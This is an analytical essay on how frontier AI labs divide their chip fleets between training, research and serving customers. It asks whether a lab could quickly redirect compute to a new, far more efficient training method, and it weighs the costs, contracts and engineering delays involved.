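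For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to decide how much of the company's compute to count as the lab's. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e, but about half of its machine learning compute went to its cloud business, and DeepMind shared the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Meta also uses its chips to choose what appears in people's Instagram feeds. Outside estimates from mid-2025, before Meta shifted its priorities towards frontier AI, put about half of its chips on that kind of work. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis.

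All five figures are closest to the "powered" level. They measure what a lab could run, so an H100 that was idle all December counts in full.

They also leave out some chips that run a lab's models. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's models on their own machines, and including Microsoft's would raise OpenAI's total by perhaps 25%, or 50% at most. It makes sense to leave these chips out here because OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the hardware, so a researcher there with a new method could not use it even if the whole company agreed.

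Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The largest runs have also grown. If Greenblatt is right, Mythos took a little over 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With an MFU of 15 to 35%, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP lasting 100 days would need between 100,000 and 234,000 H100s, or 8 to 20% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. That would leave at least four-fifths of the fleet for other work.

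### What the chips are doing

The most detailed public breakdown of a frontier lab's compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was only part of that year's research cost because OpenAI was spreading the expense over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and doubled the figure to $2 billion. With that assumption, training and research total $5 billion, and inference is about a quarter of all compute spending.

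Epoch AI estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final runs by adding up the training costs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip. Midrange values for all three give roughly $400 million. For the other models, it started from estimates of their training FLOP. The total was about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D spending, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the total.

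That percentage is uncertain. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years rather than two, R&D spending was $6 billion and the share of final runs falls to about 8%. Epoch AI added training and research together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company divides them. The total compute bill of more than $6 billion is consistent with other public information, since OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and was losing a lot of money.

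A training run that takes a tenth of a year's R&D spending can still occupy a large part of the fleet while it lasts. GPT-4.5 probably trained from about May to September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e at the start of that year to 386,000 at the end, and with steady growth it would have passed 200,000 around midyear. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which would have been between a fifth and a half of the fleet at that point. A researcher with a new method might have found those chips committed to GPT-4.5 in July, but the run would no longer have been using any of them by December.

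In 2025 OpenAI spent a reported $16 billion on compute, split roughly equally between R&D and inference, or about $8 billion each. R&D spending had grown by more than half in a year, but inference spending had more than quadrupled because customers were using so much more. R&D's share of the total therefore fell.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the cost of training the models each company released, assuming a one-quarter gap between spending and release. They converted published or estimated FLOP into dollars using the MFU ranges above and a rental price, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to estimate the uncertainty. They estimated that final training runs made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax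 and 12.3% at Z.ai.

Much of MiniMax's share depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share is 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research that went into them. Z.ai's figure for R&D spending covers only rented compute. Z.ai also owns some hardware, and counting it would lower the share of final runs.

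Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai is a frontier lab. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the period and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Final runs took a minority of R&D spending at both MiniMax and Z.ai. Companies that are catching up might be expected to experiment less and put more of their compute into final runs, since they can copy what has worked for others, but only MiniMax fits that expectation.

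The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for selling its shares to the public, which the company submitted on October 26, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the filing puts that expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier. How the total divides between uses is less certain. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of it went to R&D and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

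Less than a third of $8.945 billion is less than $3 billion, which is surprisingly little. Anthropic had $16.286 billion in revenue in those six months, so the compute for serving customers would have cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with about 49 cents for OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic's models may have become very profitable to run, and part of the difference may come from chips that other companies pay for. Epoch AI estimates that including the machines cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models would have raised its total compute by roughly 25% in 2025. Either way, the chips Anthropic paid for were mostly used for research and training.

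The split may have changed since, because Anthropic bought much more compute over the summer. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter at $9.863 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year. About half of this was for compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute it buys for several years at a time.

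Renting $5 billion worth of machines at a premium is good evidence that Anthropic's fleet was full in some sense, since a company with plenty of idle machines has little reason to do that. The operating loss in the same quarter is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the loss also reflected $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

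Demand from other labs' customers was also straining supply. When Epoch AI wrote about the hourly price of an AI chip in May 2026, it had risen by about 30% that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises work by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. High prices show that buyers want more chips than they can get, but not that each buyer keeps every chip running. A lab may hold on to idle chips because it fears it could not get them back.

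### Whether experiments can make way

No company with public figures devotes its whole fleet to one training run, which would force whoever discovers a new method to wait for the run to finish or persuade the lab to abandon it. In 2024, about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending ($4.5 billion of $6.8 billion) went to R&D other than final runs. If final runs stayed at a tenth of R&D in 2025, the other R&D was about 45% of the total, slightly less than inference. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 look more like OpenAI's in 2024, although the share of its R&D that went to final runs is unknown.

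Experiments are easier to interrupt than a final run because stopping some of them is less disruptive. Training programs regularly save their progress in checkpoints, so a lab can stop almost any run of either kind and resume it later, losing only the work since the last save. But stopping a final run delays a product that much of the company is waiting for, and the lab can't get part of that product from a half-finished run. A lab with a thousand experiments in progress can stop the hundred least promising and continue the rest.

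These shares make the problem in the opening example look manageable. Half of the median estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is about 870,000 H100e. If a tenth of that was in final runs, about 780,000 were left for other R&D. Training a model with the tenfold method at GPT-4.5's full scale would take 120,000 H100s for a month, about 15% of those chips. The lab would have to take compute from many of its researchers, but not from its customers or its current final run.

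That estimate assumes that the other R&D consists of experiments that could wait, which is only partly true. It also includes generating synthetic data for the next model, which would be late if that work stopped, and trial runs that may be nearly as big and as urgent as the final run they prepare for. Large runs whose models disappointed and were never released fall into this category too, because Denain and Wu count a run as final only if its model was released. Nobody outside the labs knows how the other R&D compute is split between these uses and the many small tests that a manager could stop with little loss.

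More basically, labs find new methods by running experiments, so the chips used for experiments are no more spare than the ones serving customers. The tenfold method itself presumably came from an experiment. Denain and Wu argue that frontier labs spend so much on exploration because they have nobody ahead of them to copy, so they have to try many plausible ideas to learn which work at scale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave most of its compute to R&D while its revenue was growing very fast, and in the following quarter it paid a premium for more compute. Its managers evidently thought that research was worth at least as much as other uses of the chips.

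The reply shows that a lab loses something by stopping experiments, but not that the loss is close to the value of a tenfold method. A lab would first stop the experiments it expected least from, which may be worth only a little more than the rent on their chips. The discovery would also make some of the others pointless, such as tests of small adjustments to a training recipe that the lab is about to replace.

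Other experiments would become more urgent. Before committing 120,000 chips to a large run, the lab would want to test whether the gain holds on larger models and alongside its other improvements. Researchers would have to find new settings for the method at each size. The lab would therefore use some of the chips it took from old experiments for these tests before it could begin the large run.

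## How much compute a new method needs and when redirecting it pays

The tenfold method in the opening example is a pretraining method, so the lab must train a new model from scratch to use it. Other methods improve an existing model, and some need no training. The compute a discoverer has to take from colleagues and customers may therefore range from almost none to a large part of the fleet.

Finding a method usually takes far less compute than using it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute behind the original paper for each. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips much slower than an H100. About half of the innovations would have needed no more than eight H100s. Epoch AI estimates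 that the largest known training run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten million times as much as the transformer experiments. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and the compute behind a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, many researchers can find a method with chips they already have, and need other people's chips only to use it at scale.

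### Methods that need a new run and methods that do not

A new pretraining method changes how a model learns from its data, for example by changing the network's design or the rule for adjusting its parameters. A finished model's parameters were learned with the old method, so the lab usually has to discard them and train from scratch.

A lab can add some improvements to a run that is already going because they don't change the mathematics. FlashAttention, from 2022, performs one of the transformer's main calculations with the same result but moves less data between a chip's processors and its memory. But a method that only helps chips do the same arithmetic faster can't give a tenfold gain. A run at 35% of peak speed, for example, could become at most 2.9 times as fast.

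Even a change to the network's design may not require training a new model from scratch. In a transformer, attention is the step that relates each token to the ones before it, and the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed a sparse version, in which a small added component picks out the earlier tokens that matter and the model ignores the rest. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes adding this to an existing model by training it further. Z.ai then did the same with *GLM-5* (2026). After a short warm-up, the conversion took 20 billion tokens of training, less than 0.1% of the model's total of 28.5 trillion, and the converted model did about as well as the original on long texts.

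Z.ai's researchers got worse results from other ways of reducing the compute that attention needs. On a smaller model, they restricted every second layer to nearby text and trained the model on another 190 billion tokens. Its score on a test of long documents still fell from 75 to 45, and with the best alternative they tried, it fell by almost six points. Someone who discovers a new method therefore can't count on converting an existing model to it successfully until somebody has tried.

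A post-training method starts from a finished base model, so the lab doesn't have to repeat pretraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as training a model to use a web browser. Most improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

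Reinforcement learning has since made post-training much larger. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Suppose a new method needs reinforcement learning equal to a tenth of the arithmetic in pretraining, and that pretraining runs at 35% of the chips' peak speed but reinforcement learning at only 10%. The new method would then occupy about a third as many chips as pretraining for the same length of time.

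A new method's biggest demand for chips may come after training, when the lab serves the model to customers. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* summarises Ord as arguing that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, which makes every answer more expensive. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. The extra cost could still matter a great deal in the first few months. Serving took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, or about 870,000 H100e at the end of the year. If a new method doubled the length of every answer, the lab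 would need another 870,000 to serve the same customers, about as much as it had for all its R&D.

An inference-time method needs no training. For instance, the lab might have its model attempt a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rule of thumb that such techniques can replace a tenfold increase in training compute with a somewhat more than tenfold increase in inference compute. When answers are easy to check, they can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training compute with a millionfold increase in inference compute.

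If a method needed ten times as much compute per answer, OpenAI could use it for 1% of requests by adding 9% to its serving capacity, or about 78,000 H100e. Using it for every request would take 8.7 million H100e, five times the whole fleet. But a researcher could try it on one hard problem right away. For methods like this, a chip shortage limits how many people benefit but does little to prevent a jump in the best available capability.

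### Matching the frontier and exceeding it

A new pretraining method has the clearest need for chips that other people are using, and the number it needs can be calculated by rearranging the formula for MFU. Suppose a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, lasts 90 days and uses H100s at 35% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Each chip then does about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, so the run needs about 186,000 chips. That is 11% of Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

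The number of chips needed depends heavily on utilization. The 35% figure is the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. At the bottom of the range, 15%, the run would need 433,000 chips, a quarter of the fleet. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, would halve either chip count. The newest models may also be larger. The forum page *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP, probably in 8-bit. A run of that size would need twice the arithmetic but do it at twice the speed, so it would again take about 186,000 chips at 35% of peak.

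If the new method is ten times as compute-efficient, the lab can match the old method's model with about 18,600 H100e, which is a tenth of the 186,000 the old method needs and about 1% of OpenAI's fleet. It could probably free that many chips by stopping some minor experiments. But the lab needs all 186,000 to get the full gain, a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the old method.

A lab can also redirect only part of its cluster. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms have made each unit of compute about three times as effective every year. Together these raise effective compute about 15-fold a year, so the tenfold gain from redirecting the full cluster equals about ten months of ordinary progress. Redirecting half the cluster, 93,000 H100e, would give a fivefold gain, or about seven months of progress, which is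 still most of the improvement.

The extra compute needed to exceed the frontier rather than match it is a larger share of a smaller lab's total. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*) that the leading Chinese labs apart from ByteDance each have at most 100 to 200 megawatts of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) implies that OpenAI's fleet draws about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, the 18,600 H100e needed to match the frontier would draw about 20 megawatts, and the 186,000 needed for the full gain would draw about 200. One of these Chinese labs could therefore match the frontier with a tenth to a fifth of its compute, but would need all of it, or more, to get the full gain.

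Switching to a new method would also take time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a lab that knew exactly how to use a rival's method would have to start a new training run, which would take perhaps three months, while the rival moved further ahead.

### Restarting a run that has already begun

A lab may learn of the new method when its current run is well advanced. Is it better to finish or to start again?

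Let the whole run, done the old way, cost 1. If a fraction *f* is complete, finishing costs 1 − *f*. The new method reaches the same result for 1/*m*, and switching costs *s*, also measured as a share of the run. The switching cost covers such things as adapting the software and testing the method alongside the lab's other improvements, and practical obstacles can make it large. Restarting is cheaper when 1/*m* + *s* is less than 1 − *f*, or

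*f* < 1 − 1/*m* − *s*

The compute already spent is gone whichever the lab chooses. It matters only because it reduces the amount left to do.

With *m* = 3 and no loss from switching (*s* = 0), restarting is worthwhile until the old run is two-thirds complete, which is day 60 of a 90-day run. If switching loses the equivalent of a tenth of the run (*s* = 0.1), the limit moves to day 51. With *m* = 1.3, these limits are about day 21 and day 12, and restarting is never worthwhile if switching loses a quarter of the run. With a tenfold method and *s* = 0.1, the limit is day 72, so even then a restart near the end is not worthwhile.

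Ordinary progress in algorithms never justifies restarting a 90-day run. At threefold a year, methods improve by about 9% in the first 30 days, but by then the run is a third complete, and a restart would need a multiplier of at least 1.5 to catch up in the remaining 60 days. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* estimates how long a run should last if it has to keep the methods and hardware it starts with. A run of length *L* does work in proportion to *L*, but a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods and hardware. If methods and hardware together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the result by a fixed deadline is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the best length is about 8.6 months. A three-month run is well below that, so only an unusually good method would justify stopping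 it.

The restart rule compares two ways of reaching the same result, but a lab with a better method will probably want a better model. Suppose the lab discovers a method that is three times as compute-efficient on day 45 of a 90-day run, and switching uses as much compute as the whole cluster provides in nine days. If the lab finishes the old run first, it can do the switching work on other chips while that run continues.

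| What the lab does from day 45 | Model as good as planned | Model worth three times the compute | Extra H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes, then does a full run with the new method | Day 90 | Day 180 | None for the runs |
| Restarts and stops at the planned quality | Day 84 | Never | None |
| Restarts and uses the full budget | Skipped | Day 144 | None |
| Runs both at once | Day 90 | Day 144 | 186,000 for 45 days |

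Restarting just to reach the planned quality saves six days if the multiplier is 3 but none if it turns out to be 2.5, so a lab would be unlikely to take the risk.

A full-budget restart is more attractive. The better model arrives 36 days sooner than if the lab had finished the current run first, but the lab releases nothing until day 144, 54 days after customers expected a new model. In general, as fractions of a run's length, the better model arrives earlier by 1 − *f* − *s* and the wait for any model grows by *f* + *s*. A larger multiplier *m* makes the better model more valuable but changes neither figure if the lab spends the same budget.

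Continuing the old training run while starting the new one gives the earliest completion date for each model. For 45 days, the lab would have 372,000 H100 equivalents in large training runs, about 21% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. When the old run ends, its chips can replace the ones taken from other work.

A lab can also keep the half-trained model and change it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a ten-month run in which OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2, changing the network, the training process or the game itself about every two weeks. To avoid the delay and expense of starting again each time, the team performed more than twenty "surgeries", which altered the model's parameters to fit the new design while preserving its skill. By the team's rough estimate, restarting after each major change would have taken 40 months instead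 of 10.

Afterwards the team trained a second system from scratch, using only the final design. It took about a fifth of the compute used for the first system and won more than 98% of its games against it. The first system, which had gone through all the surgeries, had plateaued at a lower level of skill.

A method that cut the compute needed to a fifth would have justified a restart until the original run was about 80% complete, or earlier after accounting for the overhead of switching. But the team found the final design only by working through the earlier ones. If the fivefold gain had come from twenty equal improvements, each would have raised efficiency by about 8 or 9%, too little to justify a restart except in the first weeks. A lab can therefore be right to continue after each improvement and still end up with a worse model than if it had saved up the improvements and restarted once.

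### What the displaced work is worth

A lab deciding whether to take 186,000 H100e from other uses has to know what it would lose. Those chips draw about 200 megawatts. In an interview, Dylan Patel put the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and said that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt had gone as high as $50 million. Both are annual figures. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, a SemiAnalysis article (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), gives a cost of about $12 billion per gigawatt per year, or $12 million per megawatt, and the interview also treats a gigawatt's revenue as annual.

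Over 90 days, the chips cost $490 million to $740 million and could bring in up to about $2.5 billion from customers. The lab pays for the chips however it uses them, so the cost of training on them is the lost revenue. Running both models for 45 days, as in the last row of the table, would cost half as much.

The true figure could be higher. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors simulated a frontier model on Nvidia's recent GB300 chips and found that a lab selling access at its listed prices could earn more than $100 million per megawatt per year. Newer chips also need less power for the same capacity. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the slightly older GB200, 186,000 H100e of capacity would draw about 154 megawatts. At $100 million per megawatt per year, that capacity would earn $3.8 billion in 90 days.

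It could also be lower, because these figures are averages and a lab would first slow down free users and low-priced work that is not urgent. The price of extra compute is a better guide to what a lab would lose at the margin. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that SpaceX sells large amounts of compute at a few months' notice for $30 million to $50 million per megawatt per year. At that price, the 90 days would cost $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Labs have agreed to pay such prices, so they probably expect the compute to be worth at least that much. None of these figures includes the loss from customers who leave during the shortage and don't come back.

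If the chips come from experiments, the lab loses no revenue but makes some later discoveries more slowly. OpenAI had perhaps 780,000 H100e in R&D other than final training runs at the end of 2025. Taking 186,000 of them for 90 days would remove about 24% of that compute, the equivalent of three weeks' work. If algorithms improve threefold a year and progress slows in proportion to compute, the lab's methods would be 6 or 7% less efficient afterwards than they would have been. That loss is small compared with a tenfold gain from the new method, or even a 1.3-fold gain.

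The loss might be smaller still, since the lab would stop its least promising experiments first. But a few discoveries account for much of the progress in research, so an average can mislead, and one of the stopped experiments might have led to the next tenfold method. Stopping large experiments frees the most chips, but the lab needs those experiments to learn whether ideas work at scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warns that if labs keep increasing the share of compute they give to training, they may find it harder to get enough for the experiments that produce new algorithms.

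Dylan Patel thinks labs already value research above revenue. The host asked him what investors would say if a lab with about 20 gigawatts raised the share it used for training from 60% to 70%, giving up $200 billion a year at $100 million per megawatt. Patel replied that labs would do it anyway because they expect better AI to earn them more later, and that they had probably already been moving compute from serving customers to R&D over the previous three months. If so, their managers would rather lose $2.5 billion in sales than stop 90 days of their better experiments, and a new method should first take chips from serving customers.

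### Whether a valuable enough method always gets the chips

One objection to the argument that full use prevents jumps is that a lab will move its chips if a new method is worth more than their current work. Without a method that cuts training compute tenfold, the lab would need 1.86 million H100e for 90 days to get the same model, which is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. At Dylan Patel's prices, the 90% of that compute the method saves would cost between $4.4 billion and $6.7 billion, well above the $2.5 billion of lost revenue. A method with a multiplier of 1.3 saves only $150 million to $220 million, so the lab would use it in its next planned run instead of displacing other work.

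I̶f̶ the gain were certain, the objection would succeed for large multipliers.

Nobody knows how large the gain from a new method will be until it has run at full scale. If a failed run were worth nothing, the lab should give up $2.5 billion to try the method only if it thought the method had at least a 57% chance of saving $4.4 billion, or at least a 37% chance of saving $6.7 billion.

A gain measured on small models can change at scale, and so can a training rule. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a widely used rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. They had fitted it to fairly small runs, and in 2022 a team at DeepMind found a better division. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient within the range OpenAI tested and diverge beyond it, so small experiments would have shown little reason to prefer the better rule.

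Labs therefore want evidence before they commit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on the purpose of experiments before a large run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". The article also notes that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals, despite pretraining on more data than any other model at the time, and that some people suspected it lacked the rivals' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI suggests that the labs with the most compute may prefer familiar methods because they lose more when a gamble fails, while smaller labs try riskier ideas.

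For a tenfold method, though, good evidence is fairly cheap. The lab can do the matching run on 18,600 H100e for 90 days, which would forgo about $250 million in revenue. If the result is as good as the existing frontier model, the multiplier is about ten at that scale. Suppose the lab initially thinks the method has a 30% chance of working and would be worth $5.5 billion if it did. Going straight to the full run has an expected loss of $850 million. Doing the matching run first, and continuing only if it succeeds, has an expected gain of $650 million.

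The matching run takes 1/*m* of the compute of a full one, so the same test for a method with a multiplier of 1.3 would need 143,000 H100e and forgo about $1.9 billion. A lab would have to judge such a method from smaller experiments. Full use of chips is therefore a greater obstacle to modest improvements than to very large ones, whereas the argument against sudden jumps depends on the reverse being true. Even for the tenfold method, the test would leave some uncertainty, because the full run would produce a better model than the old method ever has, and the gain might shrink as the compute increases to that level.

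If the lab does a 90-day matching run and then a 90-day full run, it waits half a year for the better model. In principle, it could do the matching run in nine days on all 186,000 chips, but extra chips rarely speed up training in proportion. OpenAI's researchers found that early in training on Dota 2, processing eight times as much data at each step, with correspondingly more machines, reached the same level of skill only about 2.5 times as fast. Large language models may do better, but a lab that wants the result of the matching run before starting the full run will probably wait weeks for it, however much revenue it is willing to lose.

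## What slows the transfer of compute inside a lab

After a lab decides to give the tenfold method 186,000 H100e, it still has to stop the work those chips are doing and get the chips working together on the new method. Other companies own many of the chips, so the transfer also depends on the lab's contracts.

### What a supply contract fixes

Cloud compute contracts normally require a lab to pay for capacity but let it choose which jobs to run. The clearest public example is in Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Forlini and the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, describe different terms for a fourth large supplier, SpaceX.

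| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same, and Anthropic can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel over a breach, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
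| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Until 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027 |

Press reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from about $550 billion to $900 billion. Forlini gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, which combines $417 billion of signed deals with an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips from 2028 to 2031. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

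Totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ because the first version of its prospectus left the overall figure blank and the separate measures in it overlap, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic has since put the figure at $895.4 billion in its November 2 amendment and $900.9 billion in its November 10 amendment, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). About half is due by the end of 2030.

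Anthropic's minimum compute payments total $70.7 billion for the year after September 30, 2026, or about $190 million a day. If it moves 100,000 chips from serving customers to a training run, those payments stay the same, so the switch costs almost no extra cash. The lab still loses whatever the chips were producing, but it has no reason to leave them idle while it decides how to use them.

Contracts fix which chips the lab gets, where they are and when they arrive. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it and has underestimated its needs. Part of the shortage is deliberate. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that Anthropic can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. A company that plans this way will usually have more customers than its chips can serve.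 Anthropic's newer approach is to secure buildings early and choose the chips later, which makes it easier to get the right kind of chip for a new method but doesn't make the building available sooner.

### Promises to customers and partners

A lab has more trouble taking chips away from people who expect to use them. Some customers pay extra for guaranteed service. OpenAI, for instance, has sold a "Scale Tier" that promises 99.9% uptime. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a lab can't pause such a service for an afternoon to reassign its chips without breaking the promise.

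Most of Anthropic's revenue is less protected by contracts. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, which is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. So Anthropic keeps chips serving customers mainly because it fears that customers who get slow answers will go to a competitor. It has been moving large customers to multi-year deals with minimum spending, which makes them less likely to leave but adds to its own obligations.

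Partners also have claims on a lab's compute. Anthropic plans to use some of its added Amazon capacity for Claude in Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to AI models. The same agreement expands inference in Asia and Europe, and chips installed near customers in Tokyo or Frankfurt are awkward to add to a training run in Indiana. A launch date can also keep chips committed for months, particularly once partners have planned their own products around it.

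A lab can still move chips when demand falls. Project Rainier is a group of Amazon data centres in three US states, where Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips in October 2025. Albergotti (2025) reports in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most of the chips did inference, and that Anthropic used some of them for training in the evenings and paused those runs during the day. So those chips switched between inference and training twice a day. But a run that gets eight hours a night needs 270 days to do 90 days of continuous training, so the full run with the tenfold method would need its chips during the day too.

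### Steps that take minutes or hours

Stopping the old job is quick once the training program has saved a checkpoint, which contains the model's parameters and the running averages used to adjust them. In a common set-up, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a storage system at Meta that could sustain 2 terabytes a second, so saving would take about seven seconds.

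Starting a job on thousands of chips used to take longer than stopping one. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper by engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports that 2,048 chips originally needed about 17 minutes just to set up communication with one another. The engineers rewrote that part of the software and cut the time to less than five seconds.

Finding suitable chips takes longer, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange results and need fast links between them. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had groups of 3,072 chips that could all communicate at full speed, but the links between groups had only a seventh of that capacity. A lab that stops a thousand small experiments scattered across its data centres may free enough chips in total and still have to move other people's jobs before it can place the new run. On the Meta research clusters described in *Revisiting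 Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), an urgent job could displace a less urgent one only after the less urgent job had run for two hours. At that pace, clearing a block of chips takes an afternoon if the displaced jobs can move elsewhere or wait.

A run can also span several sites if the lab has built the software for it. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. A lab that has never done this may have only one or two sites where 186,000 H100e can work together, even if its whole fleet is a million H100e.

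### Steps that take days or weeks

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers must divide it. They can put different layers on different chips, split the arithmetic within a layer, and run several copies of the model on different data. For its largest Llama 3 model, Meta split each layer across 8 chips, divided the layers into 16 stages and ran 128 copies, which used 16,384 chips. The run reached 41% of the chips' peak speed. When Meta switched the same chips to much longer documents, it had to divide the work differently and reached 38%. The loss was modest, but the engineers knew the model well, and a new architecture may need a division that nobody has tried.

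A new method will probably also need new kernels, the short, heavily tuned routines that do most of a chip's arithmetic. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, shows how long tuning can take. Its second version reached only 35% of an H100's peak speed. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) raised that to as much as 75%, but it came out almost two years after Nvidia began shipping the chip. It took this long even though attention was one of the most studied calculations in AI and many people had a reason to speed it up.

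The lab can start training with slow kernels and improve them as it goes, so it doesn't have to wait two years. AI has also shortened the work. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a coding agent that took days to tune a kernel used in training Gemini, which would have taken engineers weeks or months. The kernel became 23% faster on average. Coding agents have improved since, so older figures for how long this work takes are probably too high.

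Changing to another make of chip is harder. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, but its scheduling software can only send a job to chips for which someone has written a working version. Much of a training program can be reused on another make of chip, but the kernels mostly have to be rewritten. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for a particular chip, can also introduce errors.

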